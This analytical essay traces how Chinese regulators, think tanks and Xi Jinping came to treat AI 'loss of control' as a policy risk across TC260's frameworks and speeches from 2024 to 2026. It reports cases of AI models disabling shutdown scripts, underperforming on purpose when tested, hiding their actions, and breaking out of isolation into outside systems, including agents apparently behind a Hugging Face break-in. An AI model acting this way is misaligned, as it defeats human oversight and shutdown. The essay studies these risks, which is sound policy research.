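CAICT and other members used the plenary to release a revised version of the companies' commitments. According to the technology site IT之家, which published the full text in Chinese and English, the new version adds international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. Companies promise to test models before release and to study how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings, but they make no promise about systems that escape human control.

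## TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 the Third Plenum called for an AI safety supervision system without saying which risks it should cover. On September 9 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published its AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed risks. The last was that AI might someday try to take control from humans, an argument Chinese scientists had been making since at least 2021. This was the first time China had included an explicit scenario of future loss of control in an AI safety framework, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

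TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) gives its purpose as carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and does not mention the plenum. TC260 published Framework 2.0 in September 2025 and a third version in September 2026, both during the national cybersecurity week.

### Who wrote the frameworks

TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response center, is also under the CAC and organized the drafting of Framework 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework's acknowledgments include government-linked technical institutes, leading laboratories, universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Xinhua names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support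 Center among the drafters of the 2026 version. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, counts 26 participating organizations.

Many of the experts and companies that would receive the frameworks as a cue about AI risk had helped write them. To that extent, the frameworks reflect what Chinese specialists already thought. By guiding and publishing them, the CAC showed everyone else that it found those views acceptable.

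The CAC's notice on Framework 2.0 calls it a "technical document" of TC260, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, an alert from the American law firm Haynes Boone, describes the first version as non-binding guidance and compares it with the risk framework of the US standards institute, NIST. Sheehan and Singer make the same comparison, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

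Some evidence supports the view that parts of the frameworks will become binding. Four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labeling AI-generated content, had taken effect. Ten days after Framework 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. A company that ignores a framework may therefore have to comply with part of it later. But labeling has little to do with AI escaping control, so this example does not show that the passages on loss of control will also become binding.

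Geopolitechs describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to stay influential while holding back from new binding laws. It also says that many academic debates about AI governance now have little effect on policy. This is a reason to be cautious about crediting scientists in general with the frameworks, although the experts TC260 invited to draft them clearly had some influence.

### The last of 26 risks

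TC260's Framework 1.0 lists 26 AI risks, divided into those inherent in the technology, such as biased data, and those that arise from its use. Uncontrollable AI is last on the list, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order.

In a one-sentence item, TC260 writes that as AI develops quickly, it might acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek external power, "attempting to seize control from humans". In Reuters' more cautious version, TC260 says only that this "could not be ruled out".

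A program could copy itself to another server or obtain more computing power without being aware of anything, and the scenario in Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun's 2021 paper did not need a conscious machine either. By putting self-awareness in the middle of the sequence, TC260 made its scenario easier to dismiss as science fiction.

A table at the end of the framework matches each risk with countermeasures. The only technical measure for uncontrollable AI is that AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public health and safety should have efficient emergency controls. TC260 prescribes the same measure for disruption of the social order.

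TC260 addresses the framework's clearest demand for human control to users in key sectors, such as government departments and power stations. TC260 says they should keep AI under human authorization and control, and be able to switch back quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. This is a poor match for the risk of losing control, because a model that copies itself out of a developer's laboratory may never have been used in those sectors. Xi's Initiative had given the duty of keeping AI under control to developers.

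Framework 1.0 gives developers some relevant duties. TC260 asks them for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", meaning methods for making a system act on human values, and wants commercial versions to be able to revert to earlier ones. It also proposes registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold. That could cover the most powerful models, but TC260 does not set the threshold.

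The risk of AI seizing control may come last in the list only because of how the drafters arranged their categories. The single sentence about it and the borrowed countermeasure are better evidence that they had not worked out what to do about it. Still, a Chinese author writing about this risk could now cite a document written under the CAC's guidance.

### What Framework 2.0 changed

TC260 released Framework 2.0 on September 15, 2025. In the preface, it attributed the quick revision to advances in AI that had been "beyond expectation", including reasoning models and small, efficient open-source models. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, notes in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the overall structure stayed the same while each section became more detailed.

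| Subject | Framework 1.0 | Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | AI could help non-experts obtain weapons; developers should exclude sensitive training data | Keeps the exclusion and explains how models acquire the knowledge |
| AI escaping control | One sentence, under ethical risks | Adds a sudden "leap" in intelligence, under a new category of derivative risks |
| General principles | Four, none on loss of control | A fifth, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" |
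| Human decisions | Users in key sectors keep AI under human control | Humans keep the final decision, the first of the principles for trustworthy AI |
| Emergency controls | Unspecified measures in key sectors | Circuit breakers and one-click control for extreme situations |

Some accounts overstate how new the weapons provisions in Framework 2.0 were. Sheehan and Singer cite the exclusion of data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as one of its countermeasures, but TC260 had asked for this in almost the same words a year earlier. Framework 2.0 added an explanation. In passages translated by Jiang (2025) in the *China Daily* article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, TC260 acknowledges that developers often train models on broad collections of text that may contain basic knowledge about such weapons. Some systems can also look up documents while they answer (retrieval-augmented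 generation), so filtering the training data would not stop them from finding dangerous material.

In Framework 2.0, TC260 uses "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons to describe the risk that terrorists learn something governments want to keep from them. The AI system may be working exactly as its user intends, so this reference does not belong in a count of the framework's references to runaway AI.

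The concern about weapons also appears in a higher-ranking document, a white paper on arms control that China's State Council Information Office published on November 27. The white paper described the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both peaceful and military uses, as increasingly prominent. Concordia AI thinks it was the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight this combination.

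The 2025 version makes more substantial changes on loss of control. It repeats the sequence from 2024 but adds that it might begin with a sudden, unexpected jump in intelligence. If such a jump is possible, regulators cannot count on seeing a system become dangerous gradually. The new version also makes preventing loss of control, previously one risk among many, one of the principles that apply to the whole framework.

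A new appendix lists principles for trustworthy AI, starting with human control. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 calls for a control system at "critical stages" so that humans make the final decision. TC260 also suggests circuit breakers and one-click control for extreme situations. A circuit breaker normally cuts off a system automatically when it passes a set limit, while one-click control presumably lets an operator intervene by hand.

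Both are more specific than the emergency measures of 2024, but they work only if the system cannot interfere with the switch and the operator can reach it. The operator often cannot reach it with open-source models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Sheehan and Singer consider Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of such models, including the risk that criminals train malicious versions. The countermeasure is to assess more closely how flaws spread from one model to others, which they find unsatisfying.

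The framework covers nearly 30 risks, many of them more ordinary than loss of control. TC260 expanded its discussion of job losses, for instance, and added the risk that people who depend on AI tools will lose the ability to learn and create independently. Sheehan and Singer expect political control of content to remain the main purpose of China's binding AI rules.

### The third version, September 2026

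TC260 released Framework 3.0 in Jinan on September 14, 2026, two months after Xi publicly called for preventing loss of control. Much of the new material concerns systems that people already use, especially agents. The framework now includes reported incidents as well as the speculative scenario from 2024.

TC260's 2025 framework lists behavior that departs from expectations among the technical flaws of models. A model pursuing a task might obtain permissions or resources without authorization, deceive the people testing it, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. The 2024 version included acquiring outside resources as part of an ethical risk at the end of the list. The 2025 version also places it fourth in the first group of risks, next to false output and unreliable safety mechanisms.

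A box in the text gives examples from industry reports:

- Models continued working after a user ordered them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Models that recognized a test deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems.

The first example is a problem for one-click control, since the model tampered with the switch. The second resembles the testing problem that Gao and his coauthors raised in 2021. TC260 concludes that such behavior challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI and makes safety tests less reliable.

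The 2024 framework called for prompt action on threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2025 version added threats to human survival and development, and called for work on shared principles for catastrophic AI risks. Its principle on loss of control ends with "always under human control", the phrase from Xi's Initiative.

According to OhmyNews, an appendix on agents recommends giving each one its own identity and as few permissions as possible, requiring human approval for high-risk operations, and revoking an agent's credentials when it is no longer used. OhmyNews compares this to how an employer hires, authorizes and eventually dismisses staff.

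Other regulators were doing similar work. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a fuller version of the Reuters story, reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. It also quotes Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, who warned on September 1 about models that bypass their test environments and attack real systems. TC260 published similar examples about two weeks later.

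### Hong Yanqing and Wang Yingchun explain the second version

After releasing Framework 2.0, the CAC published expert commentaries on its website. Jiang reports that in one of them Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, saw a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing individual risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang thought the new material went beyond familiar subjects such as harmful content and brought humanity's long-term survival into AI safety governance. He also wanted to protect national security and social stability, which are much more common aims for a Chinese regulator.

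Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specializes in cybersecurity, was more explicit. In an explainer that Sheehan and Singer translated, he considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. He wrote that it had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations, such as people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, or AI coming to behave in ways that nobody can control.

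Hong also said the new principle on loss of control was meant to guard against runaway risks to human survival and development. The Straits Times attributes almost the same explanation to an expert commentary on the CAC's site, probably Hong's, which mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

Both men overstated how new the subject was. Framework 1.0 had already included each of Hong's examples. Wang also had a stake in the subject, since his laboratory was already promoting safety research before Framework 1.0 appeared.

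Their commentaries still gave the subject more standing. In 2023, Chinese scientists who warned of extinction had mostly done so in letters and statements signed with foreigners. Two years later, a Chinese scholar could cite a commentary on the CAC's website that treated human survival as part of AI policy. Publication did not mean that the CAC agreed with every sentence, but it was unlikely to publish a view that it wanted others to avoid.

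Some academic work on catastrophic risk appeared between the first two frameworks. One example is *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025), a journal article submitted in April by a doctoral student at the Central Party School, where the Party trains officials. Weng used the "Chernobyl accident" as a metaphor for a disaster caused by AI, complained that researchers were treating AI as an ordinary social risk, and proposed safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. The abstract refers to "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a stock official phrase about preparing for the worst, but does not mention TC260. A state grant for research on national security law funded the work.

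### How the press covered each release

The CAC claimed that Framework 1.0 had attracted wide attention at home and abroad. The foreign attention came from lawyers, standards specialists and analysts of Chinese policy, who mostly wrote for companies that wanted to know what China might require of them.

The state news agency Xinhua announced Framework 2.0 before its release. On September 8, 2025, its *China to unveil new version of AI safety governance framework* (2025) listed the framework among the attractions of the coming cybersecurity week in Kunming, along with an expo and 12 smaller forums. Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) then presented it to English readers of *Science and Technology Daily* as a response to growing opportunities and risks. Jiang's article did not appear until November 13. It put loss of control in its first subheading, quoted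 the passage about AI competing with humanity for control, and relied heavily on the explanations the experts had published by then.

When Framework 3.0 came out, TMTPost, a technology news site, and The Beijing News both published the official notice almost word for word. The notice reports that TC260 updated its classification of risks and uses the stock term "safe and controllable", but it does not mention loss of control. Readers of this coverage therefore did not learn that the committee was worried about models disabling their own shutdown scripts.

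Television coverage offered more explanation, though not necessarily of that danger. The law scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so an agent's actions online could now affect the physical world. This gave viewers a reason to worry about agents that did not involve human extinction.

A second CCTV News item, on September 17, focused on compliance. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Center wanted better testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and weak safeguards. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside organizations verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Both men's institutions had helped draft Framework 3.0, so they evidently knew what was in it, but they or their editors chose to present it as a manual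 for testing.

A framework can therefore contain a frightening claim without giving it much prominence. After Framework 2.0, the emphasis on human survival came from expert commentaries, which reached a narrower audience than the evening news.

### A medium-to-low priority

On November 24, 2025, ten weeks after Framework 2.0, the state think tank CAICT published a 58-page report that weighed loss of control against more immediate risks. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, not the CAC. It tests models and helps set AI standards.

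According to Concordia AI, CAICT proposed prioritizing risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Severe risks already appearing in current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority, because the harm is fairly small but the leaks are likely and the technology is mature. Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI are a "medium-low" priority. CAICT considers these risks very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature.

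This is consistent with TC260, which had said only that such a system might appear in the future. CAICT also recommended long-term monitoring of the risk and technical preparation for it. Near-term inspections could reasonably start with chatbots that leak data.

The method is less convincing as a guide to research. Safety techniques may take years to develop, so waiting until the technology matures could leave too little time, especially if AI can make the sudden leap that TC260 had described in September. CAICT's three criteria also don't cover whether people could recover from the harm. A company can usually repair a data leak, but nobody could correct the mistake if humans permanently lost control of AI.

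CAICT assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated two of them high risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group also tested a DeepSeek reasoning model and found content in sensitive categories in 6 percent of its reasoning processes. They called this a "new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

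CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* noted that a 2025 update reported only on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. ChinAI later withdrew its conclusion that CAICT's testing had narrowed, because it had overlooked the tests of coding models. But those tests measured faulty code and help for attackers, so they do not show that CAICT was still checking whether models seek power.

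Other experts gave the risk more weight that same month. At the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes, a group led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge released a report warning that advanced AI could threaten "even human survival". They proposed international emergency procedures, including suspending dangerous experiments and halting model deployment. The conference's official summaries barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. Concordia AI concluded from this that experts, rather than top leaders, were still driving the discussion there.

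### Whether TC260 wrote for foreign readers

The passages on loss of control could be diplomacy if TC260 wrote the frameworks mainly for foreigners, and some evidence suggests it did. The committee published every version in Chinese and English, tied the first to an initiative on global governance and repeatedly called for international cooperation. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman also cited Framework 3.0 in his September 2026 reply about American warnings, PTI reported.

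Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the frameworks' main audience is domestic. China released Framework 2.0 at a cybersecurity week for its own public, although the UN General Assembly met the following week. At the UN it introduced a different initiative, which encouraged other countries to spread AI through their economies. The frameworks have also led to Chinese technical standards, and the system for grading risks is of little use to anyone but the Chinese regulators who are supposed to adapt it.

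The expert commentaries support their conclusion, since the CAC had no need to publish Wang's explanation on its own website if it wanted only foreigners to believe that it worried about human survival. Geopolitechs adds that the CAC would probably leave international representation to a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and keep to its domestic work.

English-language state media make the frameworks sound more important than they are. Lin wrote that "the Chinese government" had drafted the second version, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) said the government had issued the third. The Chinese notice on Framework 3.0 attributes its release to TC260, so Chinese officials would recognize the framework as a technical committee's document rather than a State Council decision.

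## Xi Jinping from "unprecedented risks" to "loss of control", 2025–2026

Xi Jinping's words carry far more authority than a TC260 framework. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". He later used the term "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) at a closed meeting, in a speech that the Party published about four months afterward. In July 2026 he told an audience in Shanghai that measures to prevent *shikong* must keep up with the technology.

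On each occasion he talked mostly about other things.

| Text | What Xi said about risk | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the Politburo session of April 25, 2025 | AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" | One paragraph of eight |
| Summary of the Politburo session of January 30, 2026 | "Guard against related risks" | Part of one sentence in eight paragraphs |
| Full speech from the January session, published in June 2026 | Prepare for "technological loss of control" | Part of one sentence in the last of five points |
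| Speech at WAIC, July 17, 2026 | Refine measures to "forestall loss of control" | Two paragraphs of 15 on safety, and this clause near the end |

### The Politburo's second session on AI

The Politburo had last held a study session on AI in October 2018. The main public account of what Xi said at the 2025 session is Xinhua's summary, which CSET translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Most of the summary concerns chips, software, data, talent and the use of AI in industry.

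The seventh paragraph is about risk. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) gives the Chinese next to an English translation. The Chinese words behind "unprecedented opportunities" and "unprecedented risks" differ slightly. The opportunities are 前所未有 (never had before) and the risks are 前所未遇 (never met before). Xi then asked officials to speed up work on laws, policies and ethical standards, and to build systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies, so that AI stays "safe, reliable and controllable", the stock phrase from 2017.

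Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that the leadership had never before described AI risks as unprecedented. They also thought a whole paragraph on safety was unusual, since documents at this level often give it a sentence or two. The mechanisms were less new, as China's 2021 ethical norms and a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan had mentioned similar ones.

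Other contributors to the same forum disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far and expected new regulation soon. Helen Toner, then at CSET, was more struck by how little the message had changed compared with the technology. The summary does not mention large language models, agents or AGI. Concordia AI observed that the lecturer, computer vision expert Zheng Nanning, had rarely discussed large models in public.

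Singer and Toner were looking at different parts of the same paragraph. The word "unprecedented" was new, but Xi did not say which risks he meant, so he could be quoted by a scientist worried about runaway AI or an official worried about fraud or unemployment. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible that frontier risks had been on the agenda but could not confirm it.

Singer also pointed to Xi's remark that AI can be an "international public good". He traced the phrase to a 2024 statement from the International Dialogue on AI Safety in Venice and saw it as a sign that ideas from such meetings could enter Chinese policy. If Xi's drafters borrowed the phrase, they changed what it referred to. In 2024 Xue Lan and his coauthors had described AI *safety* as a public good, whereas Xi applied the term to AI itself, in a paragraph about helping poorer countries acquire the technology.

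Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought the existential threat on the leaders' minds was falling behind the United States, and he read Xi's call for independent chips and software as a direct response to it. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, argued that policymakers seemed tacitly willing to accept AGI if it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. On either reading, a leader can sincerely warn of "unprecedented risks" and still want to develop AI as fast as possible.

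### What others had published by April 2025

Chinese writers had been more explicit than Xi in the weeks before the session. On February 5 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, published an essay in *People's Tribune*, a journal run by the *People's Daily*. According to Concordia AI, he argued that China should put existential risks from AI on its national security agenda and create an institution to coordinate safety work, perhaps modeled on the American AI Safety Institute. He also warned against putting unexplainable AI systems into nuclear command. On April 3 he told an audience at Alibaba that existential risk was more critical than national and military security.

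*People's Tribune* printed that essay eleven weeks before Xi spoke of unprecedented risks, so its editors did not need him to use such language first in order to publish the word "existential". They may have known, however, that security officials were taking an interest in AI.

On April 15, one of those officials, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin, wrote in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, that AI could reshape civilization, the global balance of power and the way societies are governed. He called for better risk assessment to keep technology "safe, reliable and controllable". Concordia AI read the phrase as suggesting concern about loss of control. That is possible, but officials have applied it to so many things since 2017 that it is weak evidence of what Chen fears. His complaint that advanced countries maliciously block latecomers is a more specific clue to his concerns.

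Two researchers at a think tank under the science ministry had also warned on March 31 that people could use AI to design toxins or help a pathogen spread. Companies seem to have been less interested in such risks. On April 17, Alibaba and a standards institute published a safety report that described the company's testing at some length, but Concordia AI found that the report mostly concerned compliance with Chinese content rules and did not discuss catastrophic risks.

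Four days after the session, Xi visited a startup accelerator in Shanghai that focuses on large models.

### Two versions of the January 2026 speech

Xi's next relevant speech came on January 30, 2026, at a Politburo study session on "future industries", meaning technologies that are still far from the market. AI was not the main topic. According to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026), roughly a quarter of the current Politburo's study sessions have been about technology, up from around 15 percent between 2018 and 2023.

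Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, gave the lecture. Two months earlier, CAICT had rated loss of control in AGI as very severe but only a medium-to-low priority. The published summary omits what Yu told the Politburo and reduces Xi's remarks on danger to a phrase about guarding against "related risks" (CSIS translation, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, 2026).

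*Qiushi* later printed the speech itself, which appears in English as Xi (2026), *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*. In the fifth and last point of the full Chinese text, Xi repeats his April 2025 call for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. He adds that these should help China deal in advance with "new types of risk" such as technological loss of control (技术失控), the breakdown of ethical norms and the abuse of data.

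This may not be a remark about AI in particular. Earlier in the speech, Xi had named the priorities of the next five years: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and 6G. Loss of control is also a risk in biomanufacturing, where people can lose control of an engineered organism. The choice of 失控 (loss of control) may also partly reflect how it sounds next to 失范 (a breakdown of norms), as the three risks form a neat series in Chinese.

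Whoever wrote the summary dropped the whole list, including *shikong*, the monitoring systems and the abuse of data, and kept the usual line about balancing development and security. The omission of *shikong* therefore does not show that censors wanted to hide it.

The gap between the two versions matters for dating the cue. Politburo members heard the speech in January, but newspaper readers could not see the word until June. In May, the internet regulator and two other agencies listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents. Their officials may have seen the January speech in an internal document, or they could have taken the phrase from TC260, which had made "preventing loss of control" a general principle in September 2025. Technical specialists were therefore using the term four months before Xi did, as they had used "always under human control" before 2023.

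### Warnings in the days before the Shanghai speech

Xi raised the subject again on July 8, 2026, telling a large meeting of scientists and engineers that AI and other frontier technologies were being applied faster and faster and that their "double-edged sword" effect was increasingly evident. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a change of tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". "Increasingly evident" does imply that people can already see the harm, although "double-edged sword" is a very conventional image for a risky technology.

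Six days later, the *People's Daily* previewed the Shanghai conference with a commentary, bylined Huan Yu Ping (2026), that called on countries to abandon zero-sum thinking and share the benefits of AI.

A *Qiushi* essay dated July 15, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"), instead describes gradual dangers. Wen Ping (2026), a pen name used for commentary, asks whether technology serves people or people submit to technology. People who rely on accurate predictions may stop making their own judgments. Workers may become appendages to the machine, labeling its data. Algorithms that distribute information, resources and opportunities may make decisions that ordinary people can neither understand nor question, reducing them to "data nodes" in a giant testing ground.

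Wen Ping relies mainly on Marx, who held that machines extend human powers and should not come to dominate people. This is the idea of alienation, which the State Council had applied to robots in 2017. Wen Ping blames the opposite view, that algorithms should run business and society, on Western "instrumental rationalism", and also quotes the *Book of Changes* and Confucius. The proposed remedies are conventional: better laws, ethics reviews at every stage of development, clear liability for companies, and teaching the public how algorithms work.

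The essay warns that people will voluntarily hand over their decisions to AI. It does not describe a machine that resists being switched off, and it does not use the word *shikong*. A system could cause this handover while working exactly as its designers intended, so the technical remedies that Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun discussed in 2021 would not help much.

### The speech in Shanghai

Xi gave the keynote at WAIC on July 17, his first in-person appearance at the conference. Unlike the Politburo sessions, the speech was published in full the same day, in Chinese and English, as Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. He presented AI as a new engine of economic growth, praised open-source technology, announced 5,000 training places for developing countries and welcomed the new World AI Cooperation Organization.

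Near the start he asked four questions "posed by our times". One was how humans should get along with machines when machines begin to think, and another was how people can ensure *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The other two were about ethics and inequality.

In the second of his four proposals, Xi calls for AI to be a trusted tool of humanity and asks countries to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He repeats the three systems from 2025, adds laws at the start of the list, and says their goal is to keep AI "always under human control", the phrase he had endorsed in 2023. In the same paragraph, he objects to countries that stretch the concept of national security too far or put their own security above that of others, a complaint about American policy.

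Xi discusses loss of control in the second-to-last paragraph. He begins with a classical maxim about wise people adapting to changing times. He then says that the faster AI develops, the more firmly people must direct it toward good, the more precisely they must calibrate regulation, and the more promptly they must improve measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). He ends by saying that human wisdom and international consensus should always guide the technology, so that it improves human well-being.

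The official translators split this sentence up, and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" sounds routine. In the Chinese, the urgency of the measures depends on how fast the technology develops. Scientists had been making this argument since at least 2023, when Zeng Yi said that potential risks could become real within weeks.

Wen Ping had used the same construction two days earlier, writing that the more powerful the technology, the more promptly institutional norms must keep pace. The pattern is common in Party prose, so the similarity does not prove that the same people drafted both texts. If the drafters did coordinate, they replaced the blander "institutional norms" with "loss of control" in the higher-ranking text.

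Xi gave no example of loss of control. *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, called the speech his clearest remarks on AI safety to date, which seems right. It also said he had warned of autonomous systems that could evade human oversight, but the published text contains no such description. Readers who know the speech only from the foreign press may think Xi went further than he did.

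### Inherent and secondary risks

The phrase "inherent and secondary" (内生和衍生) is probably technical. Inherent risks come from the AI system itself, for example from a flaw in its design or training. Secondary, or derivative, risks such as unemployment or dependence on machines arise when people use the system widely.

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that the word "inherent" may be a sign that Xi is concerned about safety flaws in how developers design models. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote that Xi gave safety a prominent place in his remarks, whereas leaders used to leave it to the end or mention it alongside other governance topics.

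TC260's categories complicate Arcesati's inference. Its Framework 2.0 classifies the possibility of AI escaping human control as a derivative risk. If Xi's drafters were following TC260, "secondary" covers runaway AI at least as well as "inherent" does. The drafters may simply have wanted two words that together covered every risk.

### What kind of control Xi meant

Arcesati identifies the speech as Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, and thinks the term is best understood as the risk of systems misbehaving. But she does not think it is clear from the speech or other policy signals that the leadership worries about misalignment as the international AI safety community does. As she noted about the *Qiushi* essay, the Party may also be thinking of people's judgment and power.

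The speech partly supports each reading. Xi listed "abuses and malicious use" separately from keeping AI under human control, so he probably had more in mind than criminal use of chatbots. His question about thinking machines and his phrase "trusted tool" are close to Wen Ping's concerns. In his third proposal, he said that humanity's "common values", a standard phrase in his diplomacy, should shape the values of AI, an idea that censors could also find useful.

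Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected regulators to introduce stricter testing of models before release and tighter rules on what companies may publish, although Xi had made clear that China was not ready to give up open source. Those tests will be better evidence of what leaders mean by control than their statements. A regulator who fears misaligned AI will check whether a model hides its abilities or interferes with its own shutdown. The March 2025 standards, however, put violations of "core socialist values" first.

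Lu attributed the timing of the change in language to the progress of Chinese models. While they were far behind, she argued, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and concentrate on regulating applications. Now that the models are close to the frontier, leaders need to show foreign audiences that they share their concerns. She left open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves. The timing fits her account fairly well, since the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open model by number of parameters, on the day Xi spoke.

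Samm Sacks of New America attended smaller forums at WAIC where speakers raised more practical questions about control than the leaders' speeches did. These questions would arise even without superintelligence. Speakers asked whether agents should have legal status, and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal so that someone can monitor them.

### How Chinese media covered the speech

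Chinese articles on Xi's speech mostly opened with something other than loss of control. Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) led with Xi's line that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation rather than a solo. *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), from state television's CCTV News, introduced the speech as a reflection on "immense opportunities and governance challenges".

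Xinhua (2026) came closest to quoting Xi's sentence on loss of control. Its feature on the conference, which the statistics bureau's newspaper reprinted on July 22, opens by quoting the sentence immediately after it, about guiding AI with human wisdom. It then turns to the exhibition's more than 4,400 items, and its first subheading is about economic growth.

The *People's Daily* Overseas Edition built a series on Xi's four questions. For the third installment, on July 24, Wang Meihua wrote about what people lose when they let AI think for them. Teachers were complaining that homework and theses showed obvious traces of AI. Wang compared thinking to a muscle, and said students who skip the struggle with a difficult book are like people eating bread that someone else has chewed. Wang's worry is much the same as Wen Ping's, but the article is written for parents.

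A week later, *Beijing Review* published an article by Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University. The risks named in its Chinese summary are data security, cyberattacks and the development gap.

Xi's endorsement of *shikong* was the most senior the term had ever received, but these outlets did not make it their headline. His questions were probably easier to write about. A reporter can interview teachers about homework, but one writing about how China should prevent loss of control would have to explain what Xi had not.

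Academic and intellectual journals discussed the idea more directly that year. In June, 中國人工智能立法, an article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, described growing public anxiety about AI, including the long-term fear of machines dominating people. The article argued that this anxiety was a bad guide to legislation because it treats risks from different stages of the technology as if they would all arrive together. It proposed looking instead for mismatches between what a system can do and how intelligent it is.

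A mainland university journal printed a more hostile view in translation. *The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Italian scholar Cugurullo (2026), rejects what it calls the "AI loss-of-control thesis" (人工智能失控论) as a myth. Cugurullo argues that humanity has not lost control of AI, because a few powerful interests control it through undemocratic decisions. He wants citizens to be able to steer the technology or prevent its development. Chinese academics could evidently read an attack on the concept in the same year that Xi adopted it, though a foreigner wrote this one in Marxist terms.

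### The Hugging Face break-in

Xi's call for measures against loss of control could easily look like a response to a break-in at Hugging Face. The company disclosed the break-in on July 16, the day before he spoke, and OpenAI later found that its own AI agents had carried it out.

The dates rule this out almost completely. OpenAI did not trace the intrusion to its agents until July 20, three days after the speech. Xi's official English text was online by 5:40 p.m. on July 17, and it is unlikely that anyone rewrote and translated a head of state's keynote overnight because of an American company's security notice. The phrase "technological loss of control" had already been in print since June.

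Earlier events are more plausible influences. Reuters pointed out that the American government had abruptly withdrawn Anthropic's most advanced models over security concerns a month before the conference. Chinese leaders would have noticed, and the withdrawal may help explain why Xi spoke more sharply in July than in April 2025, though it cannot explain his use of a word he had already used in January.

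After July 20, Chinese writers had both a phrase from Xi and a real case to apply it to, but they did not immediately connect the two. Wang's column and Jiang's article both appeared after OpenAI's finding but were still about homework and cooperation. In Singapore, the *Lianhe Zaobao* explainer did discuss the break-in as a possible case of loss of control.

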